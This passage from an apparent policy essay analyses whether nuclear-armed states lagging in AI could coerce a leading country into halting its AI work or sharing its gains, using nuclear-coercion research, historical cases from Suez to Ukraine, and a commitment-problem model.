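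Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar case that a threshold can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Courts enforce laws that require "reasonable" conduct without defining it precisely. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone, and suggest that governments start with rough limits and refine them through discussion. MIRI's David Abecassis had objected that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that with better inspection governments could set earlier thresholds that leave more time to respond.

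*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is much gloomier about middle powers that have nuclear weapons but cannot compete in AI. It finds that they could try to use their arsenals to deter dangerous AI development, but that any nuclear red lines would be "both hazy and terminal", which makes the deterrence very shaky. "Hazy" means that neither side could say which advance crosses the line. "Terminal" means that the response would be a catastrophe instead of a series of growing penalties, so a government couldn't start small and let its rival learn.

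These positions conflict less than they seem to. Delaney's gradual escalation assumes a country that, like China, has many tools short of nuclear weapons. The bleaker finding applies to a country whose missiles are its only serious means of pressure. The jet comparison also doesn't fit such a country, because a NATO government can shoot down one aircraft and the matter may end there. The American warning about cyberattacks helps only a little, since a larger training run harms nobody on the day it begins, unlike a collapsed power grid.

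"Terminal" is too strong in one respect, because even a missile-only state can put its forces on alert instead of launching. But an alert can slow a training run only by persuading the leader to slow it, and the leader may not know what to stop if it can't tell which advance the laggard objects to. A nuclear-armed middle power therefore has some steps short of launching, but they all depend on the leader's response, whereas sabotage can achieve part of its purpose without one.

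Vague red lines also suit a demand for a halt better than a demand for a share. If the leader doesn't know what will provoke the laggard, it may hold back generally, which is what a frightened laggard wants. A demand for a share has to specify how much money or how many votes the leader must hand over. Secrecy also suits a halt better. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it, but a country that wants a share has to identify itself to receive it, which exposes it to punishment by the leader.

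### How a halt could become a share

A bare halt leaves the leader with an idle project and the laggard with no new benefits, so both have reason to look for something better. Suppose the laggard has the values in the middle row of the table, and the leader still scores 76 if it presses on despite sabotage. Pressure is worth about 66 to the laggard, before allowing for any risk of war. Both would therefore prefer a joint project that the leader values at 80 and the laggard at 70. The laggard would then have used its power to obstruct to gain a share, most likely access to the resulting AI and some say in how people build and use it.

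Rivals that are racing too can also offer to slow their own AI work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the payoffs as supporters of a race see them. Each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters. Two racing countries would therefore both gain by stopping together, and Delaney thinks that China would probably limit its own AI work in return for an American slowdown. A country too far behind to race can't offer this. The leader then scores 4 by racing and 3 by stopping, so only a threat or some other favour could give it a reason to stop. China is therefore in a better position to bargain than Russia or North Korea, even though those two may have more to fear.

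The terms on which the laggard stands down matter a great deal. If its spies discover a secret and nearly finished superintelligence project, the leader might apologise and offer some money, a shipment of chips and free use of last year's models. These token concessions would make peace look more attractive, and officials who underestimate what a hostile superintelligence could do might persuade the laggard's president to accept them. Work on the project would continue during the talks, and a few months later the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and no further need to bargain.

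In another version, the laggard and its partners make the same discovery but refuse to discuss money until the work stops. They demand concessions that narrow the gap itself, including a joint project that involves their engineers. They back these demands with serious threats, and the leader eventually agrees. All the governments involved then have some influence over what the system is for and who may use it.

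The laggard has the same leverage at the start of both stories, but in the first it gives that leverage up for too little. If the chance of domination stays at 60 percent, pressure is worth about 66 to the laggard while it has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project, but only about 46 once that chance has fallen to 5 percent. The laggard should therefore accept an offer that uses up the months in between only if the offer is worth at least 20 points to it, and a shipment of chips is unlikely to be worth that much. The offer will still tempt a government that is short of money and unsure how much time it has left, particularly as the alternative is a crisis that could end in nuclear war.

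A sensible laggard would thus want the project to stop before bargaining began, and would want inspectors who could confirm that no second project was running elsewhere. Defenders of MAIM think this need for inspection could lead to cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments won't build inspection systems without a strong reason, and that mutual vulnerability would give them one. They mention methods such as checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight that members can verify, to remove the incentive to attack first.

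The laggard could ask for the joint project to stay open to physical attack. Forethought mentions putting American data centres where other countries could easily attack them, as a way to lock in a deal. Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should want data centres in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. He also suggests leaving projects short of the highest level of computer security. Such arrangements would give the laggard more time in which it could still interfere. But the leader would have to leave its most valuable property open to attack, and companies and voters would surely object. The arrangements would also not settle the commitment problem, since the leader might outgrow them while they were still in force.

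Other demands are smaller. Forethought advises middle powers to keep a second-strike capability for bargaining leverage rather than for use. They could then press for a superintelligence that refuses to crush them. Delaney considers a similar safeguard, in which the United States would instruct its AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without this rule. He doubts that Washington would bind itself so tightly. For the laggard, such a built-in restraint is a modest governance right. It would protect the country's independence but leave the income with the leader, who might grant this restraint more readily than a seat in the laboratory.

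Countries that can't force a halt may try to obtain a share by other means. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding what chipmakers need, though the superpowers could probably replace them as suppliers within a handful of years. The remaining option it describes is a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins the AI race. The superpower must also keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. The ally would then receive whatever the superpower chose to give, and would have no recourse if it received nothing.

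## What the record of nuclear coercion shows

The arguments for and against a laggard's leverage have so far rested on reasoning and invented scores. The history of nuclear threats since 1945 offers a partial check. Political scientists have counted crises and threats to find out whether nuclear-armed states get their way more often than others, and historians have reconstructed the main confrontations in detail. None of these disputes was about AI, so their relevance depends on how closely each resembles a demand for a share of AI gains.

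### Counting crises and counting threats

In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) used the International Crisis Behavior data set and found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail against opponents without nuclear weapons, and that these crises ended sooner. The advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so a laggard facing either would fall into the less favourable group.

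*International Organization* published two studies in its January 2013 issue that reached opposite conclusions. CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) discusses both. In one of them, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig examined only crises between nuclear-armed states. He accepted that such crises are contests in risk-taking, but argued that the side with more weapons will run a higher risk because it expects to suffer less in a war. He found a strong link between having the larger arsenal and winning. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, reports that the superior side is more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

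In his summary for the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, Kroenig also reported that the data did not support explanations based on how much each side had at stake. The case for a weak state's bargaining power depends on those stakes. If Kroenig is right, North Korea's greater need would not make up for its much smaller arsenal, while Russia, whose arsenal is about as large as America's, would start from an equal position. But nobody can directly observe how much a government cares about a dispute, so researchers have to use rough substitutes, such as which country is closer to it. These can be poor enough measures to hide a real effect.

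The other study was *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. They counted threats instead of crises, using Sechser's list of more than 200 compellent threats (military threats that demand a change of behaviour). Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than threats by other states. They argued that a compellent threat works best when the threatener could seize what it wants or punish the target without losing much itself, and that nuclear weapons are bad at both. A laggard's demand for AI income would meet neither condition. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) returned to the statistics in a chapter of *Standoffs*, their book on nuclear coercion. The book also finds that a larger arsenal does not help against a nuclear-armed target, which contradicts Kroenig.

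Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, a working paper that reviews the debate, give the number of cases behind each position.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Cases involving nuclear-armed states | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | Crises with at least one nuclear-armed state | 1945–2000 | 79 pairs of states in 36 crises | Winning concessions, or making the opponent drop its demands |
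| Kroenig | Crises between nuclear-armed states | From the Korean War to 2001 | 52 pairs in 20 crises | Achieving the state's basic goals |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Military threats demanding a change | 1918–2001 | 50 threats in 39 cases | The target's compliance |

### Why the results differ

A crisis can occur without a compellent threat. Suppose the leader masses ships off the laggard's coast, the laggard puts its missiles on alert, and the ships go home. A data set of crises would record a victory for the laggard because it achieved its basic goal. Sechser and Fuhrmann would leave the episode out because the laggard demanded only that nobody attack it. Treating the victory as evidence that a state can use nuclear weapons to extract money would confuse deterrence with compellence.

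In his proposal to the Stanton seminar, Sechser objected that crisis data of the kind Beardsley and Asal used mix gains won by brute force with gains won by threats. A nuclear-armed state that overran a weaker neighbour might count as a winner even though nobody gave in to a threat. The laggard cannot overrun the leader, so wins of this kind are no evidence of its chances. Sechser added that most of the cases were minor, such as encounters between coast guards and fishing trawlers.

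The results also depend on statistical choices. Fifty-two pairs of states drawn from only twenty crises are not fifty-two separate pieces of evidence, because the outcomes for pairs in the same crisis are linked. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and called his finding "extremely unrobust". It depended heavily on how he coded the variables and which model he chose, and it understated the uncertainty. They found too little evidence to link superiority with success and put more weight on whether a state's forces could survive an attack. That would be better for a laggard with a few submarines, but only while they stayed hidden. Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflicting results partly to differences in how crises work, which make the average result change with the choice of cases and codes.

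Selection is a harder problem, because governments choose which threats to make and which to resist, and a threat that works silently leaves no record. Suppose a nuclear-armed state makes a hundred demands. In sixty cases, the target cares little and gives way after a private conversation. In the other forty, the target refuses and the state threatens it publicly, after which ten targets comply. A researcher counting the public threats would find a success rate of 25 percent, although the state got what it wanted in seventy of the hundred cases.

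The record also omits demands that a government never makes because it expects them to be refused. Suppose the government has a hundred demands but makes only ten, because it knows the other ninety would be refused, and wins three. The researcher finds a success rate of 30 percent, but the arsenal could have obtained only 3 percent of what the government wanted. The record probably omits both failures of this kind and successes that required no threat. Pakistan has borrowed from the International Monetary Fund more than twenty times, and commentators often suggest that lenders are patient partly because they fear the collapse of a nuclear-armed state. If they are right, Pakistan's arsenal has brought in money without a threat. But several nuclear-armed countries have been desperately short of cash, and none is known to have sent anything like the payment letter.

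Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether threats by nuclear-armed states fail because those states make them only in the hardest cases, and found no sign of it. Downes and Glaser note that other scholars have criticised the measure of stakes used in that test. They also point out that neither side's statistics test nuclear threats themselves. Both sides measure whether states that own nuclear weapons do better, including in disputes where nobody mentioned the weapons.

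### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser looked for cases in which a government demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use nuclear weapons if refused. They found ten such threats since 1945, in nine cases. In two of those cases, the threat was so clumsy or obscure that it barely qualified. Three threats plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

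A success rate of 30 percent is far from hopeless, but ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be between about 7 and 65 percent. Japan is also a poor guide to the AI case, because it had no nuclear weapons and the United States had already dropped two on it. Excluding Japan leaves two successes against a target that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

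Downes and Glaser expect governments to make such threats when they have a great deal at stake, care more than their target, cannot get what they want with conventional forces, feel little bound by the norm against using nuclear weapons, and have a nuclear advantage over the target. A laggard shut out of advanced AI might meet all of these conditions except the last, since no laggard has a nuclear advantage over the United States and only Russia comes close to parity. Sechser and Fuhrmann, though sceptical of nuclear coercion, also allow that nuclear weapons might give leverage when conventional forces are inadequate, the stakes are exceedingly high, or the consequences of using nuclear weapons first are much less severe than usual. They think such conditions are very rare. A wide AI gap could make the first two common, but the leader's ability to retaliate would keep the consequences of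 first use as severe as ever.

These conditions make a nuclear threat more likely, but not more likely to work. Downes and Glaser distinguish two ways such a threat can arise. Usually it grows out of a dispute in which the target has known about the other side's weapons all along. Targets that cared little about the dispute have already given way, so the ones that remain are determined. The outcome then depends on what the two governments learn about each other during the crisis, and cannot be predicted from the size of their arsenals. In the other type, the threat shocks a target that has never taken nuclear weapons into account, and the target is more likely to concede if the nuclear balance is heavily against it.

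The payment letter could be a shock of this kind. A government that thought it was building a profitable industry might not have realized it was entering a nuclear dispute. But surprise helps a threatener that can do far more nuclear damage than it would suffer, as America could against Japan. The leader has known about a laggard's missiles for decades, and its own arsenal would be at least as large. After a few days of alarm, the dispute would probably turn into the ordinary kind, in which the leader refuses to back down because it has decided it can bear the risk.

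Downes and Glaser also mention Fanlo and Sukin's argument that countries with small arsenals tend to enter nuclear crises only when they care intensely about the outcome, so their threats may be more believable than those of great powers with less at stake. This is close to the brinkmanship argument for a laggard. But Fanlo and Sukin tested their argument on Kroenig's data, which according to Downes and Glaser contain few actual compellent nuclear threats.

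### Threats to reverse a policy

In the best-known cases, one government wanted another to withdraw or stop doing something. On 5 November 1956, while British and French troops were landing in Egypt to retake the Suez Canal, the Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin wrote to London and Paris. He asked what Britain's position would be if a stronger state attacked it with modern weapons such as rockets. A day later Britain and France agreed to a ceasefire, and Nikita Khrushchev believed for years that the letters had caused it.

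Most historians give the United States more credit than the Soviet Union for ending the fighting at Suez. The pound was under heavy pressure, and Washington would not support British access to emergency loans until the fighting stopped. The Soviet Union also had few weapons that could reach Britain. Its letters may have added to the alarm, but the allies would probably have halted without them. If Suez resembles an AI dispute at all, the AI leader corresponds to the United States, which got its way by controlling money that its allies needed. The leader would have similar financial leverage over a laggard with nuclear missiles.

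The Soviet threat to China in 1969 came closer to working. After Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought on the disputed border that March, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear installations. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier. In the autumn, Beijing agreed to reopen talks on the border. Even Sechser and Fuhrmann concede that this was a success, though they call it "feeble". The two countries took decades more to settle the border. On that precedent, a laggard might frighten the leader into talks about AI. Those talks would be worth having, but the laggard would still have to negotiate for its share.

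In October 1962 the United States wanted the Soviet Union to take its missiles out of Cuba, and it did. This is the clearest success on the list, but in return President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Downes and Glaser conclude that each side achieved something. The two governments disagreed about the weapons' purpose, but both knew what removing them would involve. The removal happened only once, and American aircraft could photograph the ships as they left.

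Scholars still argue over whether America's much larger arsenal mattered in the Cuban missile crisis. Kroenig's theory implies that it did. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that it didn't. They say that Kennedy himself came to see nuclear superiority as useless, and that its advocates treat weapons built to prevent a catastrophe as though they could extract political concessions. Both views are a problem for a laggard. If superiority wins crises, the laggard usually has the smaller arsenal. If it doesn't, something else must have moved Khrushchev, and the most likely candidates are the blockade, America's overwhelming conventional strength around Cuba and the concession over Turkey. A laggard would have trouble matching the first two.

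The Cuban missile crisis shows that a government will make a concession to end a nuclear confrontation even when it is the stronger side. The American missiles in Turkey were old and Kennedy could do without them, and keeping their removal secret saved him from humiliation. This fits the argument that a laggard does best with a small demand that the leader can meet quietly. But Khrushchev won the concession by giving up missiles he had just installed in Cuba. A laggard copying him would first have to create a new danger, then offer to remove it in return for a concession.

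### Russia and Western arms for Ukraine

Russia's threats since 2022 are the closest recent test, because Russia has one of the two largest arsenals, a far smaller economy than its opponents and a strong interest in the outcome. President Putin warned when he announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen in its history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. Russian officials issued more warnings, some vague and some explicit, as Western governments considered sending each new weapon to Ukraine.

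The results of Russia's nuclear threats depended on what it wanted. It wanted NATO's armies to stay out of the war in Ukraine, and they did. The United States refused to enforce a no-fly zone, and President Biden said he would not fight a third world war there. This deterrence seems to have worked, although Western governments had other reasons not to fight. Russia also attempted compellence by pressing Western governments to stop arming Ukraine, but they continued. American rocket launchers arrived in the summer of 2022, Western governments promised modern tanks in January 2023, British cruise missiles followed that May, and Ukraine received F-16 fighters in 2024.

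Ukraine's donors used salami tactics, sending weapons that were each only somewhat more capable than the last. In November 2024 Biden let Ukraine fire American ballistic missiles at targets inside Russia. Russia published a revised nuclear doctrine, under which it would treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack. It also fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not use a nuclear weapon.

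Russia's nuclear threats also failed to stop Ukraine from retaking land that Russia had claimed. On 21 September 2022 Putin said he would defend Russian land by every available means and was not bluffing. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Within six weeks of that declaration, Ukraine had retaken the city of Kherson, which lies in one of those regions. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's own Kursk region and held part of it for months. Other governments could see that a red line around newly claimed land was less believable than one at an old border, and that even an old border could be crossed with less severe consequences than many had feared. A laggard that declared AI income a vital national interest would be making a much newer claim than Russia's claim to Kherson, so its red line would probably be even less believable.

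Russia's nuclear threats had some value to it. In March 2022 the United States rejected a Polish plan to send Ukraine Soviet-built fighters through an American base, partly because it feared escalation, and Ukraine waited two more years for Western jets. The German chancellor Olaf Scholz refused to send Taurus cruise missiles throughout his time in office. These delays may have saved Russia many soldiers and much equipment. Perkovich's account of autumn 2022 also shows how seriously officials took the nuclear danger around Kherson. Western governments were also worried about their stocks and budgets, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the threats caused.

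More recent exchanges follow the same pattern. In August 2025 President Trump said that he had moved two nuclear submarines in response to statements by Dmitry Medvedev. That October, after a phone call with Putin, he declined to give Ukraine long-range Tomahawk missiles, saying that America needed them. In November 2026, nearly five years after the invasion, Medvedev was still issuing nuclear warnings in print, which suggests that the earlier warnings had not secured what Russia wanted.

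The Ukraine case suggests that a determined nuclear power can slow a richer opponent and make it avoid the most provocative steps. A nuclear power that is behind in AI might use threats this way to delay the leader's deployment of a system for tracking submarines. But Western governments were giving money and equipment away, whereas an AI leader would be asked to give up income, and it would have even less reason to stop a project that was making it richer.

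### Paying a nuclear state

The best-known payment to a country with a nuclear programme came under the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994. North Korea had been about to extract enough plutonium for several bombs from fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor, and the Clinton administration had considered bombing the site. Under the agreement, North Korea froze its reactors, let international inspectors monitor them and promised to dismantle them eventually. In return, it was to receive two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the cost of the reactors.

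The 1994 agreement with North Korea resembles the payment letter in some ways. A poor country obtained a yearly delivery from much richer ones after a crisis in which many people feared war. In March 1994, a North Korean negotiator had warned that Seoul would become a "sea of fire". But the threat to Seoul came mainly from conventional artillery. North Korea had not tested a nuclear weapon, and American intelligence thought it might have had material for one or two.

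North Korea was paid to freeze its weapons programme. While the freeze lasted, its reactors produced no new plutonium, so the United States was safer for every year it sent oil. The payment letter contains only a promise not to launch, which would add little to the AI leader's safety. A country with a finished arsenal could freeze further production and give up some of its warheads in return for payment, and the AI leader could check some of this with inspectors and satellites. The price would then depend on how much the AI leader valued a smaller threat, not directly on how much the AI leader earned from AI.

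Other dealings with North Korea followed the same rule. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was digging an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri, and Pyongyang asked for $300 million to let them in. The United States refused to pay for access but meanwhile gave more than half a million tonnes of food aid, which it described as a separate matter. Inspectors visited the site in 1999. This fits Schelling's observation that a target can disguise its payment as aid. In 2007, months after its first nuclear test, North Korea agreed to disable its Yongbyon facilities in return for up to a million tonnes of fuel oil or equivalent help.

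At talks in Kuala Lumpur in July 2000, North Korea also demanded $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles. The United States refused and offered steps towards normal economic relations instead. Here too, North Korea was asking to be paid to stop something it was already doing. It made no nuclear threat, so the refusal doesn't prove that a nuclear threat would have failed. Still, this unsuccessful demand is the closest example of such a state seeking yearly cash payments.

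Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money and security assurances. The last warheads left in 1996, so Ukraine could not repeat the deal.

Russia's frozen reserves show how little a nuclear arsenal helps a country recover money that another government controls. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's money, most of it in Europe. In 2024 the large Western economies agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and repay the loan from the income on those assets. Because the money was its own, Russia had a much stronger claim to it than a country that is behind in AI would have to another country's AI income. Russia also had thousands of warheads,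 and its officials protested loudly. Yet at the end of 2025 the money was still frozen, and Russia's central bank was suing for compensation in a Moscow court.

### The Soviet Union as a technological laggard

The Soviet Union may be the best historical match for a nuclear-armed country that falls behind in a decisive technology. By the mid-1980s it had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads, more than any other country has ever had, but its computer industry was years behind America's. The United States and its allies had restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc since 1949 through a committee known as CoCom. Soviet leaders knew how much the restrictions hurt. They bought what they could, copied Western computers and stole designs through a large espionage programme, but they did not threaten nuclear war to make the West sell them chips.

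The controls outlived the Soviet state, and CoCom closed only in 1994. The leader denied the laggard access for more than forty years, and the laggard's nuclear arsenal did not prevent it. Goldstein and Salib's argument that nuclear weapons protect a country's territory but little beyond it would have predicted this. The Soviet collapse is also some evidence against the fear that a declining nuclear power will prefer destruction to falling behind. Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues did not use their missiles as their country lost its allies, its economy collapsed and the state finally dissolved.

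In July 1991 Gorbachev went to the London summit of the seven largest Western economies to ask for help with his reforms. He came away with technical advice and a limited association with the International Monetary Fund, but no large sum of money. That winter the American Congress approved $400 million to help the Soviet republics store, transport and destroy nuclear weapons safely, because lawmakers feared that warheads might be stolen or sold in the confusion. The sum was tiny compared with what the Soviet economy needed.

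An AI leader worried about accidents might draw the same line between safety and prosperity. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Soviet gap in computing was serious but limited. People on both sides expected it to affect wealth and the quality of weapons. A Soviet general in 1985 did not have to wonder whether the United States was building something that would find every Soviet submarine within months.

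### Seats, status and access

The most valuable governance right that nuclear-armed countries hold is permanent membership of the United Nations Security Council, which lets each of the five permanent members block almost any binding decision. Nuclear weapons did not earn them their seats, although the same five are the states that the main nuclear treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Fifty countries signed the UN Charter, which names the five, on 26 June 1945. The United States did not test the first nuclear weapon until 16 July, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

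The permanent seats on the UN Security Council went to the main wartime allies because the new organisation could not have worked without them, or because one of the stronger allies insisted on including them. Later nuclear powers have not been given permanent seats. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and has campaigned for a seat for decades without getting one. It campaigns alongside Brazil, Germany and Japan, none of which has nuclear weapons. Any change to the Charter needs the agreement of all five permanent members, and none of them has given up its privilege because another country acquired nuclear weapons.

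China is a partial exception. In 1945 its Security Council seat belonged to the Nationalist government, which retreated to Taiwan in 1949. The Communist government in Beijing tested its first bomb in 1964 and took over the seat in 1971. The bomb may have made excluding Beijing look less sensible. But the seat already existed, and Beijing gained it through a General Assembly vote with the support of many newly independent countries. A laggard that wanted a vote on how the leader runs its AI would need the leader to create a new right and accept limits on itself.

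The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 ties a privilege directly to the bomb. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and it exempts them from the inspections that other members must accept. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain led the drafting, so the strongest powers wrote rules that suited them. An AI leader seems more likely to do this than a country that is behind. The treaty also promised non-nuclear countries access to peaceful nuclear technology if they did without weapons. This rewarded restraint with shared technology, and nobody had to make threats to get it.

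India later obtained access without joining the treaty. The United States imposed sanctions on India after its 1998 nuclear tests, but ten years later the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to let it buy reactors and fuel. In return, India placed its civilian reactors under inspection and said it would continue its moratorium on testing. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia, particularly against China, and American companies hoped for sales. India's arsenal was part of the reason a special arrangement was needed, but other governments offered one because they valued India as a friend. Russia and North Korea would have difficulty gaining access to AI in the same way while they were adversaries of the AI leader.

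### A prize with no precedent

No past target of nuclear coercion stood to gain as much as an AI leader might if it could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain hoped to keep the Suez Canal in 1956, and Khrushchev wanted a cheaper way to threaten the United States in 1962. The record therefore can't show how strongly an AI leader would resist such threats.

Larger gains from AI could make the leader more or less willing to concede, depending on the demand. If the laggard asked for a fixed sum, a richer leader would miss it less and should be more willing to pay. If it asked for a tenth of the gains, the cost would grow with them. If it demanded a halt, the leader would be giving up nearly everything. Only Japan has done that under a nuclear threat, and it had already lost the war. The great powers in these cases knew roughly what they were bargaining over, whereas an AI leader and a laggard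 might both be guessing. A laggard that feared conquest by a superintelligence might also accept risks that Khrushchev and Gorbachev refused.

A record of ten threats, most of them from the Cold War, also cannot rule out a new kind of success. No recorded nuclear threat has brought in regular payments. That might mean the method doesn't work, or that no nuclear-armed government has yet been desperate enough to try it against an opponent rich enough to pay easily.

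## Whether an agreed share would still be paid once the gap has grown

An AI leader might be rich enough to pay a share easily, and might even offer one unasked, but the laggard couldn't be sure the payments would last. The two countries might agree on a share while the gap between them is fairly small, but the agreement would have to hold when the leader is perhaps fifty times as rich as the laggard and may no longer fear its missiles.

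### Why a leader might share by choice

Sharing costs the leader a smaller fraction of its output as the gap grows. In the earlier example of two growing economies, the leader's output starts at 60 and the laggard's at 40, so doubling the laggard's income would cost the leader two-thirds of its output. By year 29.7 the leader produces 6,000 and the laggard 118, and doubling the laggard's income would cost the leader 2 percent.

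The leader might also think of the money as buying safety. Suppose it values next year's income 3 percent less than this year's, and each year brings a 0.5 percent chance of a nuclear war that would end its income for good. If it earns *y* a year, its future is worth about *y*/(0.03 + 0.005). Giving away 2 percent of its income leaves it with 0.98*y* a year, but it still comes out ahead if the payments cut the yearly chance of war below about 0.43 percent. With these invented numbers, the leader should pay even for a modest reduction in the danger, provided that the laggard makes its forces safer in return.

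Governments have shared wealth for strategic reasons before. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, which rebuilt markets for American exports and tied the recipients more closely to Washington. No recipient had to threaten the United States for the money, though fear of Soviet influence was a major reason for the aid. The Soviet Union was also invited to take part, but it refused and made its satellites refuse too. A laggard on bad terms with the leader might be just as suspicious of a gift with conditions.

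A generous leader would probably share benefits, such as medicines, electrical grids or monitored use of an older model, before it shared power by giving the laggard an unmonitored copy of its best model or a binding vote. Benefits may satisfy a laggard that mainly wants its people to live better, but one that fears domination also needs some power.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller asks how a country could dissuade its rivals from attacking its AI industry. It could protect its facilities, threaten retaliation, or "reassure and reward" its rivals so that leaving it alone looks better to them than attacking. Rewards might include joint development by American and Chinese firms. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project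 without China might calm Beijing, if Beijing expected America's allies to restrain Washington.

Mueller thinks rewards may work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now. Reputations change slowly, and a suspicious government will notice whatever fits its suspicions. Sharing technology with a rival may ease its fears but also make it better able to attack. Rewards also have credibility problems, since a government can abandon a settlement or cut off trade. Mueller finds that they tend to work best when they continue over time, depend on good behaviour and give neither side much reason to cheat, but a country whose lead keeps growing has more and more reason to cheat.

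### Why a rich leader may be unable to make a believable offer

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that expects to become much stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so its weakening rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which traces several kinds of failed bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power.

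A two-period example shows how this could wreck a deal over AI. Suppose the laggard can still do something drastic now, such as sabotaging the leader's data centres until the leader accepts a lasting settlement that gives the laggard 20 percent of the leader's output in both periods. If the laggard waits, it will have so little leverage that it can secure only 2 percent of the output in the second period.

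If the leader produces 100 in each period, acting now is worth 20 + 20, or 40, to the laggard. The leader can hand over 40 now, and the laggard then has no reason to act. The deal doesn't depend on the leader's promises about the second period, which are almost worthless.

Suppose AI raises the leader's later output to 1,000. Acting now is then worth 20 percent of 1,100, or 220, to the laggard. The leader would willingly promise that much, since it would keep 880. But it produces only 100 now, and the laggard can count on only 2 percent of the later 1,000, or 20. The leader can therefore credibly offer at most 120. The deal fails because the gains come later, even though they are large enough to cover the 220.

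The general condition is short. Let Y1 and Y2 be the leader's output now and later, *s* the share that the laggard can secure by acting now, and *w* the share it could still secure later. A deal is possible only if

Y1 + wY2 ≥ s(Y1 + Y2)

With *s* at 20 percent and *w* at 2 percent, the deal fails once later output is more than about 4.4 times present output.

| Output now | Output later | Share the laggard could still secure later | Value of acting now | Most the leader can credibly offer |
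|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2% | 40 | 102 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2% | 220 | 120 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 12% | 220 | 220 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20% | 220 | 300 |

Growth alone does not make the deal fail. In the bottom row, the leader becomes ten times as productive, but the laggard keeps all its leverage and could punish a broken promise. The leader can therefore make a generous offer that the laggard will believe. The deal fails in the second row because the laggard's leverage collapses while output rises.

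These figures leave out the risk that sabotage ends in nuclear war. If that risk were 50 percent and war were worth 0 to the laggard, acting now would be worth only 110, and an offer of 120 would be enough. The laggard should take that offer whenever the risk of war is above about 45 percent. The leader may see this and offer less.

The 20 percent is also odd, because if pressure can force the leader into a settlement that still holds when the laggard is weak, something in it must bind the leader, such as a joint project that cannot run without the laggard's consent. The leader could grant the same thing without any sabotage. So the commitment problem rules out deals made only of money and promises, but it still allows a deal that gives the laggard something durable.

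### How quickly the laggard's leverage could fall

How far a laggard's leverage falls depends on where it comes from. A laggard can no longer credibly threaten to join the race once it is too far behind to catch up. Sabotage can delay a project but achieves little after the project is finished. The ability to destroy the leader's cities could last much longer, though people disagree sharply about how much longer.

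Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a lagging state's nuclear deterrent to stop working soon after superintelligence arrives. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years destroyed Iraq's army in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would probably be enough to eliminate an adversary's nuclear deterrent too, and that a few months might be enough. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is better evidence about conventional armies than about nuclear arsenals.

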